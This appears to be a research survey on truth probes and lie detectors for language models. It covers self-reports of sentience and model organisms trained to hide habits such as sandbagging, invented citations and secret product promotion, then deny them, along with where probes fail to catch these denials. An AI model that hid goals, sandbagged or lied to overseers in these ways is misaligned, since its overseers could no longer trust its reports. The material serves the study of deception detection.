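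A truth probe might also respond to political lean. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to tell left-leaning from right-leaning statements in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They did this separately for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. At the best layers, average accuracy ranged from 92 to 96 percent, so a linear classifier can readily detect lean.

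However, models do not always represent political lean as a single direction. With one method of finding directions, those for economic equality (a left-leaning idea) and state authority (a right-leaning one) had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8 of Llama3-8B, but −0.17 at layer 28. A truth probe at an early layer could therefore mix up positions that people see as distinct.

Political lean could distort a truth probe only if the direction for lean overlapped with the direction for truth. Kozlowski and colleagues' word measurements are some evidence against this overlap when the model has no persona, because "liberal" and "good" were unrelated in that condition. The evidence is indirect because goodness is not truth, but it suggests that the baseline scores reflect the content of the claims more than a general approval of anything liberal.

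### "Group X thinks so" and "it is so"

A model's information about what a group believes can look like the model's own belief. "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" is a claim about an election, while "Most Republicans think that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" is a claim about Republicans. Someone can reject the first and accept the second without contradiction. Surveys provide an answer key for claims about what a group thinks, even when there is none for the opinion itself.

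Models have a good deal of information about how different groups answer opinion questions. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang used probes to predict how 22 demographic groups answer survey questions on a wide range of topics. The probes' predictions matched the real distribution of answers 52 to 66 percent better than the models' own outputs did. They also found features that respond to particular groups, and changing these features moved the outputs towards or away from a group's answers.

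Another interpretation of the persona results is that the instruction to respond as a Republican may make the model draw on its information about Republican opinion, without changing what it represents as true about the election. The classifiers would then be detecting something like whether the group the model is speaking for accepts a claim.

Attributed claims could test this interpretation. With no persona, a truth probe should give a high score to an accurate report of Republican opinion and a low score to the same fraud claim without the attribution. If both scored high, the probe would be responding to mentions of an opinion someone holds. Under the conservative persona, the report's score should stay the same, because the survey result does not depend on who is speaking. Neither Jahanparast and colleagues nor Kozlowski and colleagues combined the two kinds of probe this way.

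### The forced choice

Some contested claims may be neither true nor false for the model, but a two-way probe cannot show this. It classifies "The state should abolish the death penalty" as true or false, just as it does "Paris is in France".

An opinion's score also need not be close to the middle. In the worked example near the start, the mass-mean probe had θ = (3, 1) and b = −10. If an opinion has the activation (6, −3), its score is 18 − 3 − 10 = 5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.993 that the opinion is true. But this activation is twice as far from the average true statement as the average false statement is, and it resembles neither group. It scores high only because it lies far along the probe's direction.

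A score near 0.5 is also hard to interpret because, as *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* points out, it could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot separate statements of this kind. The paper replaces the choice between true and false with three cases. A statement is true for a model if what the model has learned gives it enough support, false if its negation has enough support, and neither if both lack support.

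To obtain "neither" statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated names from the letter patterns of real cities, countries, drugs, diseases and nouns, and then removed names that turned out to exist. Staakess and Marbate come from this set. Their probe treats a statement as a collection of activations, one for each token, because the informative token may not be the last one. They train it in stages:

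1. A first classifier separates, for example, true statements from all others. It assumes only that each true statement contains at least one token that carries the signal.
2. The highest-scoring tokens become the positive examples, provided they come from the part that settles the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia."
3. An ordinary linear classifier learns to pick out these tokens.

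The researchers repeat this for "false" and for "neither", and combine the three rescaled scores z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither)]

Here *k* is one of the three labels. If the scores for true, false and neither are 1, 0 and 2, the probabilities are about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so a statement with some signs of truth can still be most likely "neither". A final step uses separate labelled statements to turn the probabilities into a set of plausible labels. This set should contain the right label at least 90 percent of the time on average. The probe abstains if the set is empty or has more than one label.

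Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the probe on 48 combinations of 16 open models and three topics. In 46 of them, it beat a three-way classifier trained only on the last token. Two-way probes did worse, even when they could abstain. In Llama-3-8B, a two-way mass-mean probe gave most statements about invented cities scores typical of true or false statements.

Shifting activations along the three-way probe's truth direction also changed the models' output. The researchers made the shift just before the word that completes a statement, then compared the change in the probability of the correct word with the change for random words. The standardised effect was 0.44 for the three-way probe's direction, 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' and 0.16 for the mass-mean direction, but Bürger and colleagues' probe transferred less well between topics.

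The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites either. Opposite directions would span one dimension, but these had an effective dimension of 1.93 out of a possible 2. A low truth score is therefore not the same as a high falsehood score, which matters for claims that might be neither true nor false.

Adding a "neither" class improves on the forced choice between true and false, but it may not help with opinions. The paper lists contested claims among the statements that two-way probes cannot represent properly, yet all of its own "neither" examples contain invented names, such as Staakess. A classifier trained on them could succeed by detecting unfamiliar words. "The state should abolish the death penalty" contains no unfamiliar words, and the model has read many arguments on both sides of it, whereas it has read nothing to support a claim about Staakess.

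### Relabelling the "neither" statements

There is some evidence that models do not represent all "neither true nor false" statements in the same way. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) added statements about fictional places, drugs and words, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." For cities, the average distance between the activations of true and false statements was 0.40, compared with 0.58 between true statements and those with invented names, and 2.28 between true statements and fictional ones. A probe that learned "neither" from invented names might therefore miss fiction, and models could represent opinions differently from both.

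The main experiment measures how much a truth probe depends on how such statements are labelled. The researchers first trained Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's "true" classifier with all "neither" statements labelled "not true". They then relabelled one kind of "neither" statement as true, retrained the classifier on the same activations, and counted the true statements it no longer accepted. Since the model does not change, any difference comes from the classifier's decision boundary.

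A revision in July 2026 extended the study from 16 to 21 models and found much smaller shifts. The table gives the share of previously accepted true statements that the classifier no longer accepted, pooled over all the models.

| Probe and relabelled statements | Cities | Medical uses | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, "true" classifier, invented names | 2.3% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
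| Revision, "true" classifier, invented names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Revision, mass-mean, invented names | 8.8% | 5.7% | 13.3% |
| Revision, mass-mean, random numbers | 40.0% | 53.5% | 78.9% |

The change for word definitions, from 46.8 to 5.1 percent, is so large that neither figure is strong evidence on its own. The revision's results for the mass-mean probe are more informative. When the researchers took random numbers with the same general statistics as real activations and labelled them "true", the probe stopped accepting between 40 and 79 percent of the true statements it had accepted before. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the probe's reliance on group averages rather than to instability in the models. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to add opinions to such a probe's training data, because a doubtful label for the opinions could change how the probe classifies plain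 facts.

The models' answers were less stable than the better probe's outputs. When the prompt listed the relabelled statements as true, models often no longer accepted about half of the true statements they had accepted before. A model's answer can therefore depend heavily on what else the prompt asserts, which is another problem with using that answer as a label.

Dies and colleagues also looked for themes among the true statements that the classifier lost. Rare or archaic words were a theme in 19 models, technical terms in 18, and politically sensitive categories, such as whether the Taliban is a religious movement, in five. These few political cases are the closest the study comes to contested claims, and the researchers leave disputed and opinion-based statements to future work.

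## Claims a model makes about its own nature and abilities

Some claims a language model makes about itself are as easy to check as the location of a city, but nobody knows how to check others. The table starts with the easiest. The questions about design, knowledge and experience are shortened from those Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked open models in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*.

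| Kind of claim | Example | How to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Can you process sequences of different lengths? | Read the technical documentation |
| Ability | Can you translate Welsh into English? | Set the task and mark the result |
| Knowledge | Do you know how arsonists avoid detection? | Ask about the subject, though a refusal can look like ignorance |
| Experience | Is there something it is like to be you? | No accepted test exists |

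Researchers can apply a recall-trained probe to a model's claims about experience, but at best the score would show whether the model believes it is conscious, not whether it is. Denials of hidden goals or behaviour need separate tests. Questions about the model also raise two difficulties that trivia questions avoid, because the model may have no belief about itself and may take "you" to mean someone else.

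### Whether there is a belief to detect

A model's training text includes many statements about Paris but hardly any about the model itself, since people wrote most of that text before the model existed. The model's representations of itself must come from later training, the prompt, or text about people and other AI systems. The model may have no consistent representation of whether a claim about itself is true, but a binary probe would still give the claim a score.

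Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, showed how unstable a small model's answers can be. The study asked a chat version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters each question 25 times. The model answered no to "Are you conscious?" 23 times. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes 19 times. When the prompt asked only for one word without hedging, it answered yes nine times and no 15 times. Asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with details such as walks by a river and waking to birdsong. A belief, as this report uses the term, has to be consistent, so a model like this may not have one for a probe to find, though larger models may be more consistent.

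Šekrst also traced where the denials came from. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in a text collection similar to OLMo 2's pretraining data, but about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the example dialogues that developers used to turn the model into an assistant. Šekrst concludes that trained denials of consciousness are no better evidence than trained affirmations, because neither depends on the state it describes.

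This argument is about whether a model's denials of consciousness are evidence that it is not conscious, and it does not rule out that the denials are sincere. The experiments with implanted facts suggest that training can create beliefs, so a model might represent itself as unconscious because its developers trained it to. A truth probe could detect that belief, but the belief would not be evidence about whether the model is conscious.

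### What "you" refers to

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) lists five things that "you" could refer to when the listener is a language model: the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the process currently running, the model family, the model's goal and its preferences. Hao and Ho trained five open models to identify with each of these, using 1,200 short dialogues that expressed no wishes or value judgements. Before this training, the models accepted in fewer than 1 percent of answers that an identical copy running elsewhere was them. Models trained to identify with their weights accepted it in 70 percent, and models trained to identify with the running process never did. "You are running in two places" therefore has no definite truth value until someone specifies what "you" refers to.

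In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, "You know the user's name" can be true in one conversation and false in another, even though the weights are the same.

Many models do not reliably connect "you" with the assistant's side of the conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same text in an assistant message, a user message or a system message and asked the model who wrote it. The activations distinguished the assistant's version from the other two in 13 of 25 open models, but only seven of those 13 recognised the assistant's message as their own by answering "you".

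One of the seven, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, still misread many of Kaiser and Enderby's questions about the senses. On 49 questions about senses other than sight, its average probability of "yes" was 0.56 when the questions asked about "you" and 0.04 when they asked about "large language models". Asked whether it could feel someone touching it, the model reasoned that humans have a sense of touch and answered yes. The truth classifier gave that answer a probability of 1.00. The classifier may well have been right about the question as the model interpreted it, but anyone looking only at the score would conclude that a text-only model believes it can feel touch.

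Asking about "large language models" avoids this ambiguity, but the two versions of a question are not interchangeable. A model could represent language models in general as lacking some property and itself as an exception.

### Asking models whether they are sentient

Kaiser and Enderby published their experiment in January 2026 and revised it in July. They tested eight models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. They use "sentience" to mean roughly consciousness together with pleasant or unpleasant experiences. They wrote 51 general questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", 82 about emotions and 63 about the senses. Each question has versions about humans, large language models and "you", and each version has a negation.

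The researchers compared the probability a model assigned to "Yes" with the outputs of three classifiers: a logistic regression, a mass-mean probe and Bürger and colleagues' two-direction method. All three read the activation at the end of the question, just before the answer. For each classifier and model, the researchers used the layer with the best accuracy on held-out training questions.

The main training set consists of questions with known answers about humans, language models and "you", such as whether humans can get bruises (yes) and whether language models can secrete digital pheromones (no). The recall-trained classifiers come from separate runs, in which Kaiser and Enderby used ordinary facts from the datasets of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, reworded as questions.

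To keep the classifiers from learning the answer the model was about to give instead of the true one, the researchers repeated training questions with system prompts that told the model always to answer "Yes" or always to answer "No", while keeping the true answer as the label. For the same reason, they added 100 questions about whether the model has knowledge of making illegal drugs, building weapons or committing violent crimes. They assumed that the true answer was yes and that training had encouraged models to deny it.

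The table shows results for the general questions. In each cell, the first number is the model's average probability of "yes" and the second is the logistic classifier's.

| Model and training data | Humans | Language models | "You" | "You", negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, main data | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.07 | 0.76 / 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B, recall data | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.13 / 0.06 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
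| Llama 3.1 70B, main data | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.82 / 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, main data | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.09 / 0.15 | 0.81 / 0.80 |

All three models described humans as sentient and themselves as not sentient, and the classifiers' scores broadly matched. The classifier trained on factual recall gave almost the same results as the main one, so the low scores for "you" can't come only from training questions about things that machines lack, such as pheromones.

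The logistic classifier's outputs were mostly close to 0 or 1. On these 51 questions they averaged 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so three or four of the questions probably scored near 1.

The negated questions gave less consistent results. If Qwen represents "You are conscious" as false, the negated version should score near 1, but the logistic classifier averaged only 0.65 and the other two below 0.5. Qwen's written reasoning suggests that it mishandled the negation, which could explain the low scores without its denials being insincere. In one case, it wrote that AI models have no self-awareness, then answered no when asked whether it was *not* aware of its own existence. Kaiser and Enderby accept that their classifiers only partly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition.

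With reasoning switched on, the probability that Qwen models answered "yes" when asked whether they were sentient fell with model size, from about 0.59 in the smallest to about 0.05 in the largest. The classifier's score fell from about 0.55 to 0.11. The smallest models' answers may not be informative, however. The 3-billion-parameter Llama gave a probability of only about 0.30 that humans are sentient, so it probably did not understand the questions.

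### When the classifier and the answer disagree

A classifier that detects beliefs should agree with a sincere answer, but a classifier that just follows the model's answers would agree with it too. Only cases where the classifier disagrees with the answer can distinguish the two. The table compares what different classifiers would output with what Kaiser and Enderby found for Qwen3-32B. "High" means the classifier favours "yes".

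| What the classifier follows | Ordinary denial of sentience | Same question, with an order to answer "Yes" | Denial of knowledge the model has |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coming answer | low | high | low |
| The model's usual answer | low | low | low |
| Belief, if the model sincerely denies sentience | low | low | high |
| Belief, if the model is lying about sentience | high | high | high |
| *Mass-mean result* | about 0.15 | 0.79 | low |
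| *Logistic result* | 0.07 | below 0.25 | close to 1 |

Ordering Qwen to answer "Yes" raised its probability of "yes" to nearly 1. The mass-mean classifier mostly followed this change, and Bürger and colleagues' method was also strongly affected. The logistic classifier moved much less, so it was not simply detecting the next word. However, this was a fairly easy test for the logistic classifier, because its training data included the same orders with other questions. The classifier could also be detecting the model's usual answer. Qwen may have learned that "no" is the right reply to questions about AI consciousness without representing whether that reply is true.

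Only the denials of knowledge can distinguish what the model believes from what it usually answers. Kaiser and Enderby wrote 100 new questions about cybersecurity, fraud and social engineering, topics the added training questions had not covered, and kept the ones where Qwen denied having the knowledge. The logistic classifier gave "yes" a probability close to 1 on these questions, while the other two classifiers did not diverge from Qwen's answers in this way. If the logistic classifier can detect such denials, it should also have detected a lie about sentience.

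The labels for this test are assumptions, though, because the researchers did not check that Qwen could explain, for example, how people fabricate academic papers to get them past peer review. Qwen probably knows something about most of these subjects, but its "no" could be a refusal to help rather than a false claim of ignorance. In a stricter version, the researchers kept only questions where Qwen said that language models in general had the knowledge but that it did not. The classifier still favoured "yes". This makes a lie more likely, but Qwen could sincerely believe it knows less than other models.

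A bigger problem is that the added training questions share the new questions' wording. They also ask whether "you have knowledge about" something dangerous, and the label is always "yes" unless the question is negated. A classifier could learn to associate this wording with "yes" and do well on the new questions without detecting what Qwen knows. A better test would include questions with the same wording whose true answer is "no", such as whether the model has knowledge about how a particular user's parents met. Kaiser and Enderby do not report such a control.

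It is also unclear how many denials the classifier's training data contained. The researchers dropped training questions when the model gave the correct answer a probability below 0.5, to make sure it knew the answers. If they applied this filter to the added knowledge questions, it would have removed exactly the denials they wanted to include, and they mention no exemption.

Both checks used the main training data, so they don't support the recall-trained classifier's score of 0.06. Von Klinski and colleagues also found that recall-trained probes often respond to whether a reply follows instructions. The knowledge test is some evidence that the main logistic classifier can detect insincere denials in Qwen, but without a control for wording, it is not enough to show that Qwen believes it is not sentient.

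### Suppressing features related to deception

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told models to focus on their own focus and keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what direct subjective experience there was, if any. Seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models reported an experience in 66 to 100 percent of trials. Six of them almost never did so after a prompt about Roman history or the concept of consciousness, or with no preceding prompt. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported an experience in every trial with no preceding prompt.

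Berg and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to strengthen or weaken features related to deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B. After the self-focus prompt, the model said it was conscious in 96 percent of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16 percent when they amplified them. If claims of experience were role-play, amplifying the role-play features should have produced more of these claims. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it denies experience.

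They also tried the same changes on TruthfulQA. The model answered truthfully 44 percent of the time with the features suppressed and 20 percent with them amplified, so the features seem to affect honesty or accuracy more generally. This comparison does not show whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made it less so.

Without the self-focus prompt, the model never reported an experience, whether Berg and colleagues suppressed the features or amplified them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the usual denials are lies. If the features were making the model hide a belief that it is conscious, suppressing them should have changed those answers too. Berg and colleagues also acknowledge that the model could be imitating human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case the features would not reveal the imitation.

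Kaiser and Enderby suggest that the two studies can be reconciled if suppressing the features changes what the model believes about itself, instead of stopping it from lying. Lampinen and colleagues' results make this plausible, since a scripted conversation about consciousness was enough to reverse a probe's classifications of claims on that subject. Kaiser and Enderby propose applying truth classifiers while changing the features. Researchers would also have to score settled facts under the same conditions, as a control.

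Kaiser and Enderby applied their classifier after a self-focus prompt, without changing any features. Qwen's average probability of "yes" for its own sentience rose from 0.05 to 0.31, while the classifier's score was 0.05. The control questions show that the classifier was no longer reliable after this prompt, so the gap doesn't establish that Qwen was exaggerating its experience. The classifier's average score for human sentience fell from 0.97 to 0.65. It scored the questions about "you" at 0.05 and their negations at 0.03, which means it rejected both a claim and its opposite.

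### Whether models have accurate self-knowledge

Even a sincere model can be wrong about itself. Its self-descriptions are more useful as evidence if it has privileged access to its own states, meaning information about them that outside observers lack. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites one positive result from Binder and colleagues, who found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when those other models had trained on records of that behaviour.

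Other apparent successes have simpler explanations. In one experiment, a model correctly reported its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Song and colleagues later found that such reports rely on surface cues that anyone could use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for grammar: models' stated judgements matched the probabilities they gave to sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models gave.

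Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised a more direct test in which researchers add a vector representing a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters reported an injection in 54 percent of coherent trials, and it reported none in 30 trials without an injection. But it named the right concept in at most 14 percent of trials at any layer, and about three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

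The injection also produced some false self-descriptions. At one setting where detection worked well, the model claimed in 29 percent of trials that the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual but cannot reliably identify it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question how much even the detection of injected thoughts shows. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Neither model could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from manipulated activations when given both as options. The models' reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd, including odd text.

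Singh and colleagues also re-examined a task in which models predict how strongly their activations favour a learned fact over a false claim in the prompt. Simple classifiers given only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", did about as well as the models or better. So success on this task is not evidence that a model can inspect its own beliefs.

Training can sometimes produce accurate self-reports even when it includes no examples of such reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as choosing a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had random preferences over five attributes, such as noise and price, and the model could learn these preferences only from examples of choices. The researchers then asked the model how much weight it gave each attribute.

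Early in training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the preferences shown by its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. In 32 further pairs of models, Atkinson and colleagues compared the parts of the trained network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that did not. Accurate reports therefore seem to draw on some of the same internal information as the choices.

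A truth probe would not detect this difference. At the early stage, the model might represent its mistaken report as true, and a perfect belief probe would then give that report a high score.

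## Claims a model makes about its own goals and hidden behaviour

Suppose developers ask a model whether it is hiding a goal from them, and it says no. A model with nothing to hide and a model with a secret would give the same answer, so the text tells the developers very little. If a truth probe gave the denial a low score, they might conclude that the model believes it has such a goal. That conclusion rests on five premises:

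1. The model has a belief about whether it has the goal.
2. The belief is active when the model answers, so that it affects the activations the probe uses.
3. The model encodes this belief the way it encodes recalled facts.
4. The probe detects the belief and not something that goes along with it, such as an instruction to deceive.
5. The threshold that separates true from false in the probe's training data also separates them here.

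The premises matter just as much when the probe gives the denial a high score. If the model has no belief about its goal, or the belief is inactive, the denial contradicts nothing the model represents at that moment, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag it, although the goal might be real.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can provide one clue among several in an investigation, which only requires it to pick up something correlated with lying. The strong hope, which needs all five premises, is that a detector can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95 percent confidence.

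### Whether the model has such a belief

A model can hide a habit without having any belief about it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* illustrates this with animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need the toilet may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A bluffing poker player, however, acts on a belief about what an opponent will think. If researchers train a model to deny having hidden goals, the denial may be more like the opossum's reflex than the poker player's bluff, in which case a probe would have no lie to detect.

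The usual way to tell these cases apart is to infer a belief from what someone wants and does. People can safely assume that a dog wants food, so its behaviour around an unattended plate helps show what it believes. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and that is what researchers are trying to find out when they ask about hidden goals. A chat model acts only by making statements, so researchers can compare its statements with each other but not with other behaviour. The paper suggests that agents operating software may provide clearer cases.

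A goal could guide a model's behaviour even if no activation represents the goal or the fact that the model has it. A chess program, for example, may often play a certain kind of attack although no part of the program represents that attack, because it chooses each move by a new search.

Prompting a model to lie doesn't avoid the problem. In one scenario from MASK, Ren and colleagues' honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret agent who must tell the President whether documents under the White House are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. Other prompts seem to change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to give up the claim. Telling it to "Pretend you are Qwen"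 did not have this effect. If Gemini sincerely believed it was Qwen, a probe that classified "I am Qwen" as honest would be correct, but a tester who had labelled the statement a lie would count that result as an error.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. In several cases the creators had checked only that the models showed the behaviour. One group wrote that its models, trained to underperform on purpose, "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

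Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when describing itself. Without additional training, it falsely confessed on four of 22 questions, including by saying that it had a hidden objective. Asked about four specific habits it did not have, it confessed in 17.5 to 20 percent of cases, compared with at most 2.5 percent for two recent Qwen models. A version that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no to "Do you have a secret objective?", which is too inconsistent to count as a belief.

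### Models trained to hide a habit

Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 organisms that reason openly about a hidden habit and then deny it in their answers. There are seven types, which they trained on two models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. (They dropped one of the 14 combinations because it did not lie consistently.)

| Organism | Hidden habit |
|---|---|
| Animal welfare | Dodges or reframes requests that could increase animal suffering |
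| Contextual optimism | Praises work uncritically if the user seems to be a researcher at Anthropic |
| Invented citations | Makes up references when answering questions about AI safety |
| Self-promotion | Presents itself favourably compared with other models |
| Maths sandbagger | Gets maths questions wrong on purpose when they are in English |
| Gender secret (female) | Assumes that the user is a woman and adapts its answers |
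| Gender secret (male) | Assumes that the user is a man and adapts its answers |

For each type, they wrote a system prompt describing the habit and instructing the model to deny it. They ran the original model with this prompt on about 2,000 questions, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections to the responses, and trained the model on the corrected responses without the prompt. When asked whether the user is male or female, a trained model organism reasons that it knows the user is female but should deny knowing, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender.

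The researchers kept a denial only if the model's reasoning clearly showed that it believed what it was denying, to make sure that the denial was a lie. But the training data included reasoning, so the organisms might only have learned to recite it. The researchers therefore gave two kinds of organism new tasks where the secret would matter without anyone mentioning it. One task was to translate a diary-like sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms behaved as expected in 60 percent of cases on the older Qwen model and 78 percent on the newer one, and the sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of new maths questions. These results are good evidence of a belief, but not proof. For the other seven organisms, the only evidence is their reasoning.

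Four of the 13 organisms, the gender ones, are an awkward test of claims about goals because the information they hide is a fact about the user. Their denials misreport the information the model has, but that information is closer to a recalled fact than to a belief such as "I underperform on purpose".

Both of the probes in the study learned from simple facts:

- **The Apollo probe** follows a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Its training data combine factual statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset with system prompts that call for honesty or deception. Each statement stops five words before its end, and the probe uses the last five tokens that remain. The missing words usually settle whether a statement is true, so the probe mostly learns how an instruction to deceive changes the activations.
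- **The did-you-lie probe** is new. The model says which country a famous city is in, after instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. It then answers the question "Did you lie in the last message?", and the probe uses the activation at its yes or no. Since "no" follows both honest answers and some of the lies, the word alone does not settle the label.

The researchers trained new probes on every organism, so the probes did not fail merely because fine-tuning had moved a direction found in the original model. For comparison, they tested a classifier that uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions, without any activations. The table gives medians for the original models' prompted lies about trivia and for the organisms' trained denials.

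| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained denials | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The drop could come from the fine-tuning or from the kind of secret. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues put the gender instructions into the system prompt of an unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B, which gave it the same secret and the same order to deny it. The Apollo probe still failed, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. The did-you-lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the Apollo probe does not generalise to this kind of lie at all, whereas the did-you-lie probe is weakened by fine-tuning. They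 ran this control only for the gender secret, so it is unknown whether either probe would detect a prompted denial of a goal.

A language model that judged the full transcripts, including the reasoning, did far better than the probes, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained denials. This figure overstates the judge's ability, because the researchers had discarded every denial whose reasoning did not reveal the secret. Each remaining lie therefore came with the evidence that the judge looks for, and a model that hid its goal without writing about it would have been left out of the test. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this bias and explain that the problem is circular, because proving that a model is lying is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases that they can detect by some other means.

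### Whether the belief is active

The prompted control changed where the model got the secret, besides changing the training. The secret was in the prompt, so the model could read the fact that contradicted its denial. A fine-tuned organism has to recall that fact from its weights, and it may not always do so.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Telling FIBS*. They used one organism of each of Cooney and colleagues' seven types, all on Qwen 3.6 27B, and added an eighth of their own. They trained their probes on a much broader collection of lies, nearly all of which contradict something in the transcript or a well-known fact. The main probe is a small network that combines six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. After each denial, they appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and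 "No". For honest examples, they used the same organism's denials of habits it did not have.

| Organism | AUROC, denial alone | AUROC, after an example of the habit | AUROC of the model's own answer, denial alone | Lies caught at 2% false alarms, denial alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Contextual optimism | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 37% |
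| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Maths sandbagger | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Gender secret (female) | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Gender secret (male) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |

On the maths sandbagger, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63 when the transcript contained just the question and the denial. It rose to 0.93 when the transcript began with a maths question that the organism had deliberately got wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the organism does not necessarily believe it has the habit until an example triggers it.

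A probe could also separate the lies from the honest denials by detecting that the answer before them was bad. In the version with examples, the lies came after an answer that showed the hidden habit, while the honest denials came after an ordinary answer on another subject. This explanation is more plausible because "Did you respond truthfully?" could refer to the earlier answer too. Asking the sandbagger about a habit it lacks, straight after a sabotaged maths answer, would show which explanation is right.

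A second way of reading the activations also gives evidence that the belief isn't completely inactive. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text. Given the sandbagger's activations and no examples of the habit, it reached an AUROC of 0.80. It used many more activations than the probe did, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the activations evidently contained some information that the probe missed. Hollinsworth and colleagues also suggest that the wording of the sandbagger's reasoning may matter. It reasons that it is "trained to underperform", whereas a gender organism reasons that it *knows* the user's gender.

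The Bird Labs organism is stronger evidence that context can switch a belief off. It recommends a fictional company called Bird Labs to people asking about graphics processors, but only if the system prompt identifies them as enterprise customers. It did so for 158 of 159 questions from enterprise customers and none of 159 from free users, though the weights were the same and the prompts differed in only one line. It told both groups that it had no hidden goal. At the threshold that caught 94 percent of the lies to enterprise customers, the probe flagged only 2 percent of the same denials to free users.

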